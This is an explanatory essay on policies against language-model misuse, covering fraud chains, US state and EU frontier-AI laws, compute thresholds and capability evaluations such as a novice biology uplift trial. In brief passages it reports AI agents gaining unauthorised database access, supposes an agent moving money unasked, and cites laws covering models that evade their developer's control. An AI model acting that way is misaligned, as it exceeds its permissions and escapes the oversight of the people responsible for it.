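# Policies against the misuse of language models: safety audits, limits on behaviour and oversight

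## What misuse is and where policy can intervene

A language model is a computer program that produces text in answer to a request. Many current models also write software, make images or speak. Most people use them for ordinary work and study, but some use them to defraud others, break into computers or spy on people, and governments fear that someone will use one to build a weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes scammers who clone a voice to pose as an executive or a relative, and criminal groups and state-linked attackers who use AI to hack. The evidence on weapons is less direct. In 2025, several developers (the companies or groups that train models and decide how to release them) added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

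Policies against misuse are the measures that governments, developers and outside auditors take to counter it. Some are laws, while many are promises or company rules. They take effect at different stages, from choosing training data to prosecuting a fraudster.

### Misuse, malfunction and loss of control

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which leaves out accidents and incompetence. They admit that the term is political, since people disagree about what counts as harm. In October 2022, for example, the US government restricted exports of AI chips to China, partly to hinder domestic surveillance that it considers misuse, but a state that runs such surveillance is unlikely to call it misuse. Fraud is an easier case because almost everyone agrees that it is harmful.

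A model can also be used in a crime without making much difference to it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a set of draft guidelines for developers, therefore counts only marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what existed without it. A related term, uplift, refers to how much more a criminal can do with the model than with the other tools available.

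Misuse can look the same to the victim as other kinds of harm. Suppose a bank customer loses money. If a fraudster used a model to write a fake letter from the bank, that is misuse. If the bank's own chatbot gave the customer a wrong account number, the model malfunctioned and nobody meant any harm. If an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision) moved the money without being asked, the bank has a problem of control. Cases like the last one have already occurred. Singer and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify* that models have gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

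Distinguishing misuse from malfunction and loss of control matters because the remedies differ. An identity check at sign-up may stop a fraudster, but it won't stop an agent from exceeding its instructions. Some remedies overlap, however. A test of how well a model can hack is relevant to both risks. This overlap may be why most laws on frontier models (the most capable models of their time, usually defined in law by the computation used in training) cover all three problems together.

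California's SB 53 is typical. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature names "malicious uses and malfunctions" together and defines catastrophic risk in three branches. A model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. Cyberattacks and theft by false pretence count under the second branch only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so the definition excludes a hacker who directs a model step by step and a gang that runs its own scam with a model's help, however much it steals. The law firms Davis Polk (2026) and Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations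 on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), describe much the same wording in the laws of New York and Illinois. These laws leave everyday AI-assisted fraud to older criminal law and developers' own rules.

### How a model gets from training to its users

The developer first collects a huge number of examples from across the internet and filters out duplicates and some harmful material. During pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months, gradually adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but no particular purpose.

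In post-training, the developer shapes the base model into something useful. People compare or rate its answers, and further training rewards the kind they prefer. This stage also includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Refusal training is a safeguard, which is any measure meant to stop a capable model from helping with harm. The developer can add more safeguards when it builds the model into a product such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. A common safeguard at this stage is a classifier, a separate program that labels requests or answers as allowed or not.

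The developer then chooses how to release the model, and this choice determines which policies remain possible. If it offers the model as a service, users send requests to computers the developer controls, either through a website or through other companies' software. The developer can log those requests, improve a filter quickly and close an account. If it publishes the weights, anyone can download this open-weight model and run it on their own machines. Researchers and poorer institutions gain a great deal from that, but the developer cannot recall the weights or see what people do with them, and users can remove the safeguards more easily. Anderljung and Hazell point out that switching off the safety filter in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion took trivial effort.

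Capabilities can also spread without a release of weights. In distillation, someone trains a smaller model on the answers of a stronger one, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have needed as few as 1,000 answers to produce a highly capable model. Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so there are few frontier developers, but far more people can adapt somebody else's model.

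### Following one fraud campaign

A gang that wants finance officers at a few hundred companies to pay false invoices might use spear phishing, which means sending each person a tailored message that appears to come from someone they trust. This is slow to do by hand, because the gang has to pick its targets, research each one and write to each in a plausible voice. Automation removes much of that labour. In 2018 researchers built a system that sent phishing tweets tailored to their recipients. In a small experiment it worked much faster than a human operator and drew a similar share of clicks, though its model was primitive by later standards.

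Policy can do little against this gang before a model is trained. A developer can remove some kinds of dangerous material from the training data, as OpenAI did with violent and sexual images for its image generator DALL-E 2. But a false invoice reads like a real one, and removing everything that helps a model write one would also leave it unable to write a convincing business letter for honest customers. Checks on who rents large amounts of computing power would not catch the gang either, because it doesn't need to train its own model.

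The developer can do more before release. It can measure how much the model would help with such a campaign, train it to refuse obvious requests and decide whether to publish the weights. It can also set a limit in advance. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) gives the example of a developer that aims never to deploy a system that significantly increases the risk of fraud.

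A developer can ask customers to identify themselves at sign-up and check their answers against lists of known scammers. This works only for models offered through a service, so a scam gang can avoid the check by downloading an open-weight model, though that model may be weaker.

While a model is in use, its developer can't tell from a single letter about an overdue invoice that a user is committing fraud, but can suspect it when one account generates two hundred such letters, each to a different finance officer and in the name of a different supplier. For this reason, Anderljung and Hazell favour looking at a user's behaviour across many outputs over filtering each output alone. They add that such detection often works best when its details stay secret, which is hard to reconcile with the demand that developers disclose how they manage misuse.

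Once someone has sent scam emails written with a language model, the model's developer can no longer see them, but other companies can still intervene. Mail providers can block the messages. Researchers at Microsoft and Google once estimated that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in stopping it. Banks can question unusual payments, and the law can give them a reason to do so. American rules limit how much a cardholder owes after fraud, which pushes card issuers to spend money on security.

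After harm has occurred, policy can still support investigation, punishment and repair. Police may be able to trace an account through the developer's logs. President Trump's executive order of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Attorney General to give priority to existing laws on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud where offenders use AI in breaking into computers. A gang that only talks its victims into paying also commits wire fraud, but that priority does not clearly cover it. Many victims are too embarrassed to come forward, so official figures understate the problem. Repair can include changing procedures. In 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to send 1,001 comments to an Idaho consultation on public health insurance. Officials took the comments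 seriously until the student admitted sending them, and the federal government's comment website later added tests to screen out automated submissions.

### Acting early or acting late

Anderljung and Hazell call this sequence the Misuse Chain and divide it into the capabilities a person needs, the harm that follows and the response. They think later interventions are generally better targeted, because by then someone can see what the user produced and did with it. Restricting the capability itself is less precise, but they consider it justified where later measures fail, where the harm is very large, or where the restriction barely affects honest use. Fraud meets these conditions poorly, since mail filters, banks and courts can all intervene later. Chemical weapons meet the first two well, because they can do very large harm and no safeguard comparable to a spam filter exists for a nerve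 agent. In 2021 two researchers showed that a drug-discovery program could propose more than 40,000 toxic molecules within hours.

They also offer a formula for the trade-off between preventing misuse and hindering use. In slightly simplified form:

(number of misuses × average harm) / (number of uses × average benefit) × (share of misuses caught / share of honest uses caught by mistake)

The full version includes another factor, which is how strongly the measure affects the cases it catches. If that effect is the same for honest and dishonest users, the result is the harm prevented divided by the benefit lost, and a measure is worthwhile when this ratio exceeds 1.

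To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose one request in 1,000 serves a fraud, and each such request does 50 times as much harm as an honest request does good. A filter that stops 80% of the fraudulent requests and 2% of the honest ones scores about 2, meaning that the harm it prevents is about twice the benefit it blocks. If it stops 5% of the honest requests instead, the score drops to about 0.8 and the filter does more harm than good. When misuse is rare, a small change in the rate of mistakes can change whether the filter does more good than harm. In practice, nobody knows most of these quantities precisely, especially the average harm, so the formula is more useful for identifying what people disagree about than for resolving the disagreement.

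### Three families of instruments

Audits before release test what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. The developer's staff usually lead them. They run capability evaluations, which test the model without its safeguards on a range of tasks, including dangerous ones. They also red-team the system, which means making authorised attempts to make it fail. Outside evaluators and government institutes also examine some models.

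Limits on behaviour restrict what a model will do and for whom. The developer imposes most of them, through refusal training, classifiers, account checks and a usage policy, which sets contractual rules on what customers may do. Companies that build applications on someone else's model inherit its risks and can add their own limits. Websites that host open-weight models can prohibit abuse in their terms of service and report signs of it.

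Continuing oversight starts at release. Developers watch for suspicious accounts, state agencies collect reports of serious incidents, and prosecutors pursue offenders. Continuing oversight also includes third-party audits of a company, because they recur for as long as the company operates. In these audits, an outside body uses non-public information to check the developer's claims and practices against a standard. The U.S. AI Safety Institute describes roles for eight groups besides the original developer, from cloud providers to ordinary users who report what they see.

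Each type of policy has gaps that the others have to cover. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will perform in real use, and determined users can sometimes get harmful answers despite its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* therefore recommends several layers of protection, along with preparation for the incidents they fail to prevent.

### Commitments and laws since 2019

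Developers took the first steps themselves, and legislators later turned some of their practices into duties.

- In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, the smallest version first, because it feared misuse of the full model.
- In July 2023 leading developers made voluntary commitments on, among other things, testing their models, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights from theft.
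- In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, documents that explain how they assess and manage severe risks.
- The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, is a binding regulation for the whole European Union that includes duties for developers of general-purpose models.
- California's SB 53, which became law on September 29, 2025, is a transparency law for frontier developers and, according to a California Assembly analysis, much narrower than SB 1047, the bill that the governor had vetoed the year before.
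- New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and again in amended form in March 2026, is a similar disclosure and incident-reporting law that takes effect on January 1, 2027.
- Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the US government access to certain frontier models before release.
- Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, follows the California model and adds a yearly audit by an independent third party.

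## Deciding which misuse, models and companies to cover

Before anyone can test a model or audit a company, a policy must specify which harms it covers, which models and companies it binds, and at what point between training and harm it applies. These decisions depend on one another. For example, a rule about biological weapons can reasonably cover only a handful of very capable models, but a rule about fake nude images with the same limit would miss most offenders, because small and old models can make such images too.

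### Catastrophic harm and everyday harm

The American state laws on frontier models deal with catastrophic risk and set a high threshold for it. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, California defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. All of that harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with weapons, carries out attacks or crimes unsupervised, or evades control. Damage to intangible property counts, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not.

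These numbers exclude nearly all fraud. Suppose a gang persuades 200 finance officers to pay false invoices of $50,000 each. The loss is $10 million, 1% of the threshold. To exceed it, the gang would need more than 20,000 such victims, and a court would have to treat all the payments as one incident. Even then, the definition would not apply if members of the gang directed the model themselves. The weapons branch has no condition about human oversight, so it covers a person who gets a model's help with a nerve agent, provided the attack could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

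Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, contrasts this focus with "more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation, or privacy concerns". The legislature deliberately kept the law narrow. In the findings that open SB 53, it says it wants to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but concedes that their models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that California may then need another law.

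The EU AI Act covers more, placing extra duties on models with "systemic risk". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of the provision, this means a significant impact on the EU market through a model's reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum death toll or financial loss, so a wave of automated fraud could arguably qualify. But the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the Act is hard to use against ordinary scams such as fake invoices, which older models can also write convincingly.

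Legislators tend to deal with everyday abuse one subject at a time. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts at least fourteen US states that passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products that year, and reports similar cross-party interest in laws on non-consensual intimate imagery. The chatbot laws mostly concern what a product does to its own users, which is closer to malfunction than to misuse. Laws on intimate imagery target people who deliberately harm others, and there is no reason for these laws to depend on how much computation went into the model.

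The U.S. AI Safety Institute, then part of the federal standards agency NIST, wrote draft guidelines (NIST AI 800-1) that cover both future dangers, such as an AI-assisted biological weapon, and present ones, such as sexual images of children. The first draft, released in July 2024, left out bias, discrimination and hallucination (a model's confident false statements). CDT and Data & Society, two American non-profits that work on civil liberties and the social effects of technology, objected that people can deliberately use a model to discriminate or spread falsehoods. They feared that developers would take the omission as permission to care less about misuse that harms marginalised groups. They are right that deliberate discrimination fits the usual definition of misuse, but hallucination fits it only when somebody exploits the false statement on purpose.

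### Choosing models by computation, revenue or capability

Legislators use measurable proxies for danger because a list of dangerous models by name would go out of date within months. The most common proxy is training computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* (text as of July 2026), the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and count later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. New York's law applies only if someone develops, deploys or operates the model at least partly in the state, and it exempts universities to the extent that they do academic research, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act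 Comparison Chart* (2026).

Computation has the practical advantage that a developer can work it out before training starts. This matters in California, where the Department of Technology must review the law's definitions and favour ones that developers can apply early, that are simple and that outsiders can verify. Computation is simple and can be applied early, but it is harder to verify because outsiders can only estimate how much a secretive company used.

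The amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough guide to its danger, though. The U.S. AI Safety Institute describes measures like this as useful in some cases but of "limited precision", with an uncertain relationship to misuse. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, reports that critics of SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, feared that a fixed threshold would come to capture routine models while missing smaller ones that became dangerous through more efficient training. A threshold can also miss a model distilled from a stronger one with little computation, and it doesn't count the extra computation a user can apply when running a model.

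In 2021, researchers used a specialised program on a 2015 MacBook to generate 40,000 toxic molecules. The state laws would not apply to such a program, whatever its size, because they cover only foundation models, which learn from broad data and can adapt to many tasks.

The rules also have a gap in how they cover people who adapt an existing model. Under the Commission's guidelines, these people take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. California defines a frontier developer by how much computing power the developer used, which seems to leave out anyone who lightly adapts another developer's model. Stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model takes far less computation than either threshold.

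The thresholds are easier to change in the EU than in California. The European Commission can amend the EU figure itself through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. California's Department of Technology can only recommend a new figure to the legislature, and must consider each year whether to do so, starting by January 1, 2027.

The state laws place heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier developer whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates are included, a small laboratory owned by a technology giant counts as large. The threshold keeps these duties off companies that cannot afford a compliance department, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up can raise billions from investors and train a leading model before it sells much, and a group that gives its model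 weights away may never earn much.

Measured capability comes closest to what legislators care about. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, and the US government's voluntary arrangement of June 2026 relies on a classified cyber benchmark. But a test result depends partly on how hard the tester tries. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Response to US AISI RFC* (2024), a comment on the first draft of NIST AI 800-1, cites a finding that changes in prompt format alone could shift a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The researchers therefore regard measured performance as a lower bound. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns of the opposite error, in which a cheap benchmark suggests a danger that a more realistic test does not confirm. A company also cannot know a model's score before training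 it, which makes it hard to plan for duties that depend on the score.

### One company with two models

A hypothetical company has $200 million in yearly revenue, no affiliates, and customers in the EU, California and Illinois. It trains one model with 3 × 10^25 operations and later another with 2 × 10^26.

| Law | 3 × 10^25 operations | 2 × 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Full duties for systemic risk | The same |
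| California SB 53 | None | Basic duties of a frontier developer |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 1, 2027 | None | Basic duties of a frontier developer |

In the EU, whether the Act covers the company's models does not depend on its revenue. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 operations or of learning that it will. It must test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. It also has the duties of every developer of general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. Releasing the model under an open-source licence would not remove any of these duties.

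The company can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. This argument is more plausible for the first model than for the second. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the company of its decision. If the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from when the model crossed the threshold, so the company gains nothing by waiting for a decision before it complies.

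Neither state law covers the first model, although its training took three times the European threshold. The second makes the company a frontier developer as soon as training begins. California then requires it to:

- publish a transparency report by the time it deploys the model, covering such things as intended uses and restrictions on use;
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger;
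- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk;
- refrain from retaliating against employees who work on such incidents and report a serious danger.

The protection for employees refers to foundation models in general, so once the company is a frontier developer, the protection also covers an employee who reports a catastrophic danger from the first, smaller model. But the company does not have to publish a safety framework or summaries of its risk assessments, because California requires those only of large frontier developers.

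Illinois will impose much the same basic duties, with 72 hours to report most incidents. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the signed act, large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement and pay fees from 2027, and have a safety framework and yearly audits from 2028. At $200 million in revenue, the company is exempt from these extra duties. SB 53 and the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version of the Illinois law, both limit their main civil penalties to large frontier developers. A smaller company must therefore report a catastrophe but faces no such fine if it doesn't. If its revenue passes $500 million, the heavier duties apply from the next calendar year, even if the model has not changed.

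Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in those states anyway. The GW Regulatory Studies Center, a university research group, goes further and argues that together the laws bring American regulation closer to the EU's. But the EU and the states still differ widely in which models they cover. In Europe, the full set of duties applies to a model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, while the three states impose none specific to that model unless the law there changes.

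### What restrictions cost honest users

A policymaker who has chosen which harms and models to cover still has to decide whether to restrict a capability in advance or act after someone misuses it. Anderljung and Hazell argue that nearly every attempt to stop misuse also hinders legitimate use, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. Much of the problem is that developers lack context, since a thief and a security consultant can both ask for the most effective ways to hack a certain network. Filters also make obvious mistakes. The image generator DALL-E 2 rejected Anderljung and Hazell's request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat.

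Restrictions meant to prevent misuse can harm more people than the user whose request fails. If developers keep their best models from academics for fear of misuse, society loses the help of some of the people most likely to find the models' faults. Preventing misuse also has wider benefits. Email, for example, would be much less useful without spam filters.

Whether a restriction does more good than harm often depends on how accurately it detects misuse. Anderljung and Hazell mention an early OpenAI tool for recognising AI-written text, which caught 26% of it but also flagged 9% of human writing. Suppose a fraud filter had the same rates, one request in 1,000 served a fraud, and each of those did 50 times as much harm as an honest request did good. By their formula, the harm the filter prevented would equal only about 14% of the benefit it blocked.

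They still argue for restricting some capabilities, by analogy with nuclear weapons. Defending against a nuclear weapon is difficult, and deterring an attack by threatening retaliation risks escalation, so states try to stop the weapons from spreading. They would also restrict a capability that has so little legitimate value that society loses almost nothing without it. Their example is DeepNude, an application that removed people's clothing in photographs.

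Very large harm can justify a restriction even when a tool does more good than harm overall, because it is then worth the effort to make the restriction precise. A company could keep drug-discovery software on its own servers, withhold highly toxic compounds and let researchers who work on countermeasures apply for access. Anderljung and Hazell accept that a determined person could build a similar program, since the original program used public data and software, but they think it is worthwhile to reduce the number of people who can.

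They also favour measures that barely affect honest users, such as marking a model's output, which leaves a marketing email just as useful but helps investigators trace a scam. This protection is limited because a fraudster may be able to remove the mark by having another model paraphrase the text. Keeping a database of outputs would not depend on a mark, but it raises privacy concerns.

### Harm beyond what existing tools allow

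Any such calculation depends on how much harm to attribute to the model. A chatbot that repeats a dangerous fact found in every library adds little risk. The U.S. AI Safety Institute therefore applies the marginal risk test in NIST AI 800-1. The Institute points out that criminals may already have better tools than a model, and that existing controls on physical materials may do more to determine the real danger.

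A model's marginal harm depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a gang steals $100,000 a month with ordinary software and would steal $130,000 with a new model. The model's marginal harm is then $30,000 a month. If a rival's open-weight model already lets the gang steal $125,000, the new one adds only $5,000. Successive developers could each show that their own release made little difference, even though the releases together had made the gang much more successful.

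SB 53 contains a limited version of the test that avoids this problem. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer cannot use a rival's chatbot as the baseline. The exclusion applies only to information, so a developer cannot rely on it when a model carries out an attack itself.

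The first draft of NIST AI 800-1 drew comments from more than 70 experts. Several wanted the institute to give marginal risk more weight, but for different purposes. The Stanford researchers asked it to affirm that its advice on monitoring should not discourage open release "absent evidence of marginal risk". *NIST Draft Guidance Inherently Hostile to Open Source AI Models*, from the think tank TechFreedom, called for a test that also counts benefits, as another federal agency had done in a report on open-weight models. The AI Alliance, a coalition that supports open development, urged NIST to follow established work on marginal risk. Abbate and Lekas, writing for a software industry association, proposed using the test to distinguish the risks of widely open models from those of more controlled ones. That could lead to stricter treatment of open models, contrary to TechFreedom's aim. ICLE,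 a law-and-economics think tank, objected more broadly that the draft's approach to risk assessment was too restrictive.

The Stanford wording puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a release. This matters because a developer cannot recall published weights, and good evidence of risk is hard to get before release. The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledges that an organisation may be unable to replicate a criminal's resources, and that rehearsing some attacks realistically would be dangerous or unethical. A lack of evidence may therefore mean only that nobody could run the right test. The opposite rule, requiring developers to prove that a model adds no risk at all, would end open release because no developer can prove this.

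The institute's second draft partly addressed these criticisms. NIST's January 2025 announcement, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, lists among the main changes a greater emphasis on marginal risk and support for applying the guidelines to open models in proportion to their risk. Agreeing to assess marginal risk doesn't settle how much added risk is acceptable. CDT and Data & Society had asked for clearer guidance on setting that limit and for more openness about how developers set it. Without a shared limit, one company could release a model while another withheld one with the same measured added risk.

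## Measuring how much a model would help a misuser

A developer that sets a limit on added risk has to estimate that risk before release, when outsiders have not yet had a chance to misuse the model. The usual method is a capability evaluation. Evaluators run it without the model's safeguards because a refusal doesn't show what the model could have done, and because somebody may later find a way past the safeguards. Separate tests check whether the safeguards work.

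### From a threat to a threshold

An evaluation starts by specifying who might misuse the model and what harm they would attempt. In its *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the developer Anthropic uses two such threats for chemical and biological weapons. A model counts as CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and as CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts whose talent limits the development of new weapons. Beginners are easy to recruit for a CB-1 test, but testing for CB-2 requires problems that challenge leading scientists. Fraud requires different scenarios. In early 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a method for measuring how much text models can assist in three complex kinds of fraud and cybercrime.

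The evaluators then break the threat into tasks that they can run safely. To measure how much a model would help a novice build a virus from its genetic sequence, the research group Active Site chose five laboratory tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The virus was a common laboratory tool, not a pathogen. The result depends on how much of the real difficulty these stand-in tasks include. Active Site provided the laboratory and the materials, so its trial could not show whether a novice could obtain them.

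The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance. Evaluators switch off classifiers or use a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. They also give the model tools, such as web search, and a scaffold, which is software that lets it use those tools and divide up a long task. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, two weeks of work on one model's scaffold raised its success rate on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points.

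A score also needs a baseline. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% on AISI's private biology questions, and by 2025 the best models scored about 60% higher than that, or roughly 61%. This comparison shows that a model can outscore experts, but not how much it helps a beginner. The right baseline for that is a similar beginner with an ordinary internet connection and no access to the model.

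Finally, the developer compares the result with a threshold it set in advance, so that it cannot change the threshold once it has a finished model to sell. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking. At this level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at this level even for use inside the company.

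But the thresholds are written in words, while most tests produce numbers, so somebody has to judge whether the results meet the threshold. When Anthropic decided in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, points out that this verdict depends heavily on evaluations run by people, which outsiders cannot easily repeat. Setting a threshold in advance only weakly constrains a company that wants to release a model if the company also interprets words like "meaningfully".

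### Question sets, agent tasks and trials with people

Evaluators can carry out the test in three main ways. They can ask the model hundreds of questions and score the answers automatically. They can give it an agent task, such as breaking into a simulated computer network, and see how far it gets alone. Or they can run a randomised uplift trial, in which they randomly assign people to work with or without the model.

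| Method | Cost | Speed | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | About $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology sets | Quick to repeat on each new model | Whether the model has expert knowledge |
| Agent task | Rises steeply with the length of the task | Quick to repeat, but tuning a scaffold can take weeks | Whether the model can do the job alone |
| Randomised uplift trial | $1.9 million for Active Site's trial | Eight weeks in the laboratory and over a year in all | Whether people achieve more with the model |

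The dollar figures come from METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), an essay by one of the trial's organisers, published by a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. The essay presents the need for skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money, since the trial occupied four people for more than a year. Evaluators can spread the cost of a question set by reusing it, but models now get high scores on most of these sets within months, and a high score then no longer helps anyone decide whether a model is safe to release.

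Agent tasks are better for measuring hacking risk than biological risk, because a model can carry out much of a cyberattack itself, while a person still has to handle the cells in a biology experiment. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but nobody knew whether its answers would help a beginner in the laboratory.

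### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which Active Site tested how much language models help novices with laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

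The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Other results looked better for the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they finished about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A statistical analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated the gain on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. But the researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so its result is more a reason for further study than a finding.

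The participants' habits help explain the modest effect. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, ahead of any single model. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often produced wrong DNA sequences, errors that a novice could not easily spot. Four in ten participants with models never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine.

Studies that involve no laboratory work find much larger gains. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had models with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of computer-based problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). AISI found that non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus (2.8 to 7.9).

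Odds differ from probabilities, which matters when comparing these figures. Suppose 20% of the internet-only group had written a feasible protocol. Their odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives 1.175, which corresponds to a success rate of 54%. The success rate would therefore have risen by a factor of 2.7, while the odds rose by a factor of 4.7.

The most likely explanation for the gap between these studies and Active Site's is that it is easier to help someone write a plan than carry it out. However, AISI reports that novices in its own laboratory studies succeeded at hard tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more succeeded more often. Hong and colleagues found no such link between use and success in cell culture. The link AISI found may only mean that the keenest participants both asked more questions and worked harder.

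### What a small trial can rule out

Active Site's result is easy to misread as proof that models gave no help. A simplified trial shows why it isn't. Put 75 people in each group, and suppose 4 succeed without the model and 8 succeed with it. The success rates are 5.3% and 10.7%, a difference of 5.3 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much that difference would vary by chance from one trial to the next, is:

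√(0.053 × 0.947 / 75 + 0.107 × 0.893 / 75) ≈ 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the result, so it runs from about −3 to +14 points. The interval includes zero, so the trial has not shown any uplift, but it has not ruled out a gain of as much as 14 points either. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 5.3% to 10.7%, the researchers would need about 400 people in each group.

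Active Site's organisers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish, and 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a difference of roughly that size. The tasks turned out to be far harder than they expected. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the success rate observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which is about the size of the effect in the example above.

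The same formula gives an interval of about −9 to +6 points for Active Site's own result. That excludes a gain of 15 points, which METR's essay gives as an example of a larger effect, but not a gain of 3 or 4 points. A policymaker may well care about a gain that small if the weapon could kill thousands of people.

So a developer has to decide where the burden of proof lies as well as what the threshold is. If the rule allows release unless a trial demonstrates uplift, a small trial favours the developer because it will rarely demonstrate any. If the rule instead requires the trial to exclude a gain above 10 points, the result of the 75-person example would block release even though the trial found no significant effect. Neither rule is obviously right, but a developer that chooses between them after seeing the data can justify almost any decision.

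Even a precise result would not show how much the danger has risen. Before the trial's results were known, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would finish. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they later thought a fivefold uplift in a future trial would go with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimates of the danger fell into a narrower range after they had seen the results and one another's forecasts.

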